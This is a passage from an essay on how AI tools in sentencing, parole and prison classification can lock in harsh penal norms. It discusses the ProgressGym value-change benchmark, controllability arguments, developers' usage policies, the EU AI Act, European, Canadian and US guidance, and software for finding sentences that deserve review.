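A third option is to train AI on how values change, instead of on the values of one moment. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tests for this, and mentions the end of inhumane punishments and the abolition of slavery as examples of moral progress.

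*ProgressGym* uses 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th century to the 21st to train 18 language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion for each century. The models stand in for people of the time, and a questionnaire of 5,104 items measures their values on 19 dimensions. The AI being tested has three tasks. In *Follow*, its values have to stay close to those of each century as the centuries pass. In *Predict*, it scores higher the more its values resemble those of later centuries. In *Coevolve*, it also influences the simulated people, because their models are retrained on its output, and its score depends on how far their values move towards those of later centuries.

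The researchers compared "lifelong" methods, which retrain the AI on each century's preferences in turn, with "extrapolative" methods, which project the trend forward and train on the projection. If approval of some punishment had fallen from 70% to 60% to 50%, a simple projection for the next century would be 40%. They combined both approaches with RLHF and DPO, two standard ways of training on human preferences. The table gives the better result for each lifelong method and for the more complex of the two projections.

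| Task | Lifelong, RLHF | Extrapolative, RLHF | Lifelong, DPO | Extrapolative, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Predict | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | 38.6 | failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across tasks. Neither approach was better overall. On the Predict task, which was designed to reward prediction, simply retraining with DPO did slightly better than projecting. The failed run had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, so nobody could score it. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also acknowledge that the historical models only partly reflect the values of their periods, and nearly all the text is in English.

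A deeper problem with using this method on prisons is that the tests can show whether an AI keeps up with changing values, but not whether today's sentences are cruel. Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction is progress, so the tests treat later values as better. But the American imprisonment rate more than quadrupled between the early 1970s and the late 2000s. An AI that projected the trend from 1980 would have predicted the norms of 2000 well, and it would have recommended more and longer prison terms. The latest century in the data is also our own, so an AI can get a perfect score by sharing present values.

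Tracking changes in people's moral views is difficult even over a few days. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 400 people responded to moral dilemmas in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Some people's answers were unstable, and models trained on their earlier answers made more errors as time went on. A developer would have to decide which of these shifts were real changes of mind and which came from tiredness or haste. An AI that treated every shift as moral change could change its penal norms in response to a week's crime news.

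### Control with imperfect values

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that imperfect values are no reason to stop making AI controllable, even though it may seem dangerous to build AI that reliably carries out values we can't be sure are right.

This seems right for courts, because a legislature that shortens a sentence needs AI that will reliably apply the new law.

Making a tool controllable does not settle who controls it. A corrections department could use a perfectly controllable tool to keep a cruel cut-off in place for decades and apply it more consistently than its staff could. The reply therefore works best with measures that make officials revisit their decisions and let outsiders see them.

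### Which measure affects which mechanism

The most direct way to address severity is to include the harm of custody in the tool's objective. The cut-off in the rule for pretrial detention should account for both the harm to the defendant and any increase in his later offending. If officials have to state these as numbers, a defence lawyer can ask why a month in jail counts for so little. This changes the cut-off but does not correct data that reflect earlier sentences, and officials can still set the numbers far too low.

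A clear forecast helps people have that argument. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), advice from computer scientists to the US Justice Department's research agency, recommends that tools give a specific figure, such as a "7% probability of rearrest for a violent felony". A judge who sees a score of "8 out of 10" could think the defendant is dangerous, even though his chance of arrest for violence might be only 7%. The response also recommends keeping systems with secret workings or data out of pretrial detention, sentencing, parole and prison classification.

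Retraining a model after a reform keeps old cases from outweighing new ones, but it can't remove the feedback loop by itself, because the new sentences may already reflect the old model's advice. Developers should record which sentences judges gave with the AI's help, and give more weight to sentences given without it or to judges' first drafts. Without that record, developers can't separate the judges' own opinions from the model's influence.

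Expiry dates are meant to stop rules from staying in force through inertia. A legislature could provide that a parole cut-off lapses after three years unless legislators vote to renew it. If prisoners get ordinary hearings after a lapse, officials who want to keep the cut-off have to defend it in public. But if nobody can get parole until there is a new cut-off, prisoners who might have been released stay in prison because of the legislature's delay. Renewal could also become a formality, so legislators should be given figures before the vote on how many people the cut-off kept in prison and how many of those released did not reoffend.

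Human review gives the AI less weight in a decision. In the table at the start of this section, cutting that weight from 80% to 20% lowers the final sentence from 7.2 years to 5.2, because the judges in the example favour five years. Where reviewers favour ten, human review helps keep the harsh norm in place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

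Banning AI for a particular use ends its influence there. A ban makes sense where a mistake does grave harm and is hard to correct, such as putting a prisoner in isolation because software predicts violence. But it doesn't change the norm itself, since officials isolated prisoners long before they had software. A broad ban would also rule out tools like Virginia's, which recommend alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders.

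### What laws and official guidance cover

Developers' usage policies mostly regulate who makes the decision, and none of the three rules described here depends on whether a sentence is too long. In late 2025, Anthropic prohibited using its models to make sentencing or parole decisions, including decisions about eligibility. OpenAI banned automating high-stakes decisions in areas including law and law enforcement without human review, and Google had a similar rule about human supervision. A judge who reads an AI's draft and signs a 55-year sentence would probably comply with OpenAI's and Google's rules. Anthropic's ban is stricter, but it is less clear whether it covers advice that a judge is free to reject.

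Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so many recidivism tools are probably exempt. The Act classes those as high-risk, along with systems that help judges interpret and apply the law.

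Developers of high-risk systems have to check their data for bias, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk of a feedback loop in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This duty may not cover a norm that is equally harsh to everyone, since "biased" usually means unfair to some group. It also may not apply to a model that developers replace every few years with a newly trained one. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so courts shouldn't assume they are already in force.

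The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in prisons and probation in October 2024. It says AI use should be necessary and proportionate, respect prisoners' dignity, and not replace human contact with staff. The last point addresses the severity of punishment more directly than most rules on AI do. If cameras and software let one officer watch 50 isolated men instead of five officers, isolation becomes cheaper and lonelier, even if the software is accurate and treats every group alike.

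No Canadian legislature has yet passed a law on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published in October, makes 29 recommendations to fill this gap. According to CBA National, the report draws on consultations with more than 1,400 people and calls for a public register of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) also mentions proposals for mandatory impact assessments, continuous auditing and guarantees of judicial independence. The commission also wants Ontario's legal aid service to train defence lawyers and support test cases about AI.

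These headline recommendations are mostly about rights, reliability, discrimination and openness, but several could also address how severe punishment is. The recommended legislation would require AI systems to comply with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment, and would apply a precautionary principle. An impact assessment could estimate how many extra days people will spend in custody because of a tool, if whoever writes the assessment form asks for that estimate. Continuous auditing would be especially useful for keeping present penal norms from becoming fixed if auditors tracked average sentences as well as errors.

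American guidance leaves more to each agency. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, published in March 2026 by a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, sets out a five-phase process for choosing and monitoring AI systems. It includes a protocol for prohibited systems and a final phase of ongoing reassessment, which agencies could use to regularly revisit a cut-off.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) applies this process to hypothetical uses of three kinds of tool: software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and AI that classifies state prisoners. The third is the most relevant here, since a classification can decide how isolated a prisoner is. The case studies ask agencies to consider matters such as the tool's purpose, the people it affects and the agency's capacity for oversight, but don't approve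 or reject any product. An agency that thinks isolation is overused could raise that under "purpose", but one that doesn't could follow the same steps and classify prisoners much as before.

The rules cover accuracy, bias and human control in some detail, but they address severity mainly through general duties to respect dignity and avoid cruel punishment. This is because people who disagree about whether robbers deserve five years or ten can still agree that a tool shouldn't make mistakes or treat Black defendants worse. Legislatures set the length of sentences in criminal codes, and many would object if an AI regulator tried to do it for them. But a regulator could require agencies to publish a tool's effect on time in custody without deciding how long that time should be.

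### Using AI to find sentences that are too long

Software can also search for past sentences that deserve review. Since 2019, California law has let district attorneys ask a court to reconsider a sentence that no longer serves justice. The state later funded a pilot programme for such reviews in nine counties. Redo.io, a Californian data project, searches prison records for people whose sentences may qualify.

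In 2021 California cancelled most one-year additions to sentences for earlier prison terms, including for people already serving them, and required the corrections department to send the courts a list of those affected. If the records are good, a database can produce most of such a list without AI. Language models could help by searching a 300-page file for details the database leaves out, such as a defendant's age, his minor part in the crime, or abuse by the partner he later attacked.

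In another invented example, lawyers have time to read 500 of 10,000 prisoners' files, and 300 of the prisoners have a good case for a shorter sentence. If the lawyers choose files at random, they will find about 15 of these cases. If they read the 500 files that the software ranks highest, and one in five has merit, they will find 100. A false alarm takes a lawyer an hour or two to check, which is much less serious than a false alarm that keeps someone in jail.

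The other 200 people with good cases are still in prison, however, and they are worse off if officials treat the list as complete. A prosecutor might tell one of them that the software has already looked at his case. To prevent this, people who aren't on the list need to be able to apply directly, and lawyers should read a random sample of the files the software ranked low.

Software can search for unusually long sentences, or compare old sentences with current law to find prisoners who did not benefit from a later reform. Neither search finds a cruel sentence that is common and still lawful, so somebody has to set a different standard, such as an upper limit on years served or a review for every prisoner over 60.

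The criteria can also preserve present norms. Many reviews begin with nonviolent offences because prosecutors find those cases easiest to defend in public, but people convicted of violence serve most of the very long sentences. Software that ranks prisoners by the classes they have completed will favour those whose prisons offered classes. Ranking by predicted risk could keep prisoners from getting a review because of the same factors they cannot change that keep others from getting parole.

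Training data also needs to include sentence reductions. If a court cuts a term from 20 years to 12 but the archive keeps only the original judgment, a model trained on that archive to predict sentences will learn 20 years.
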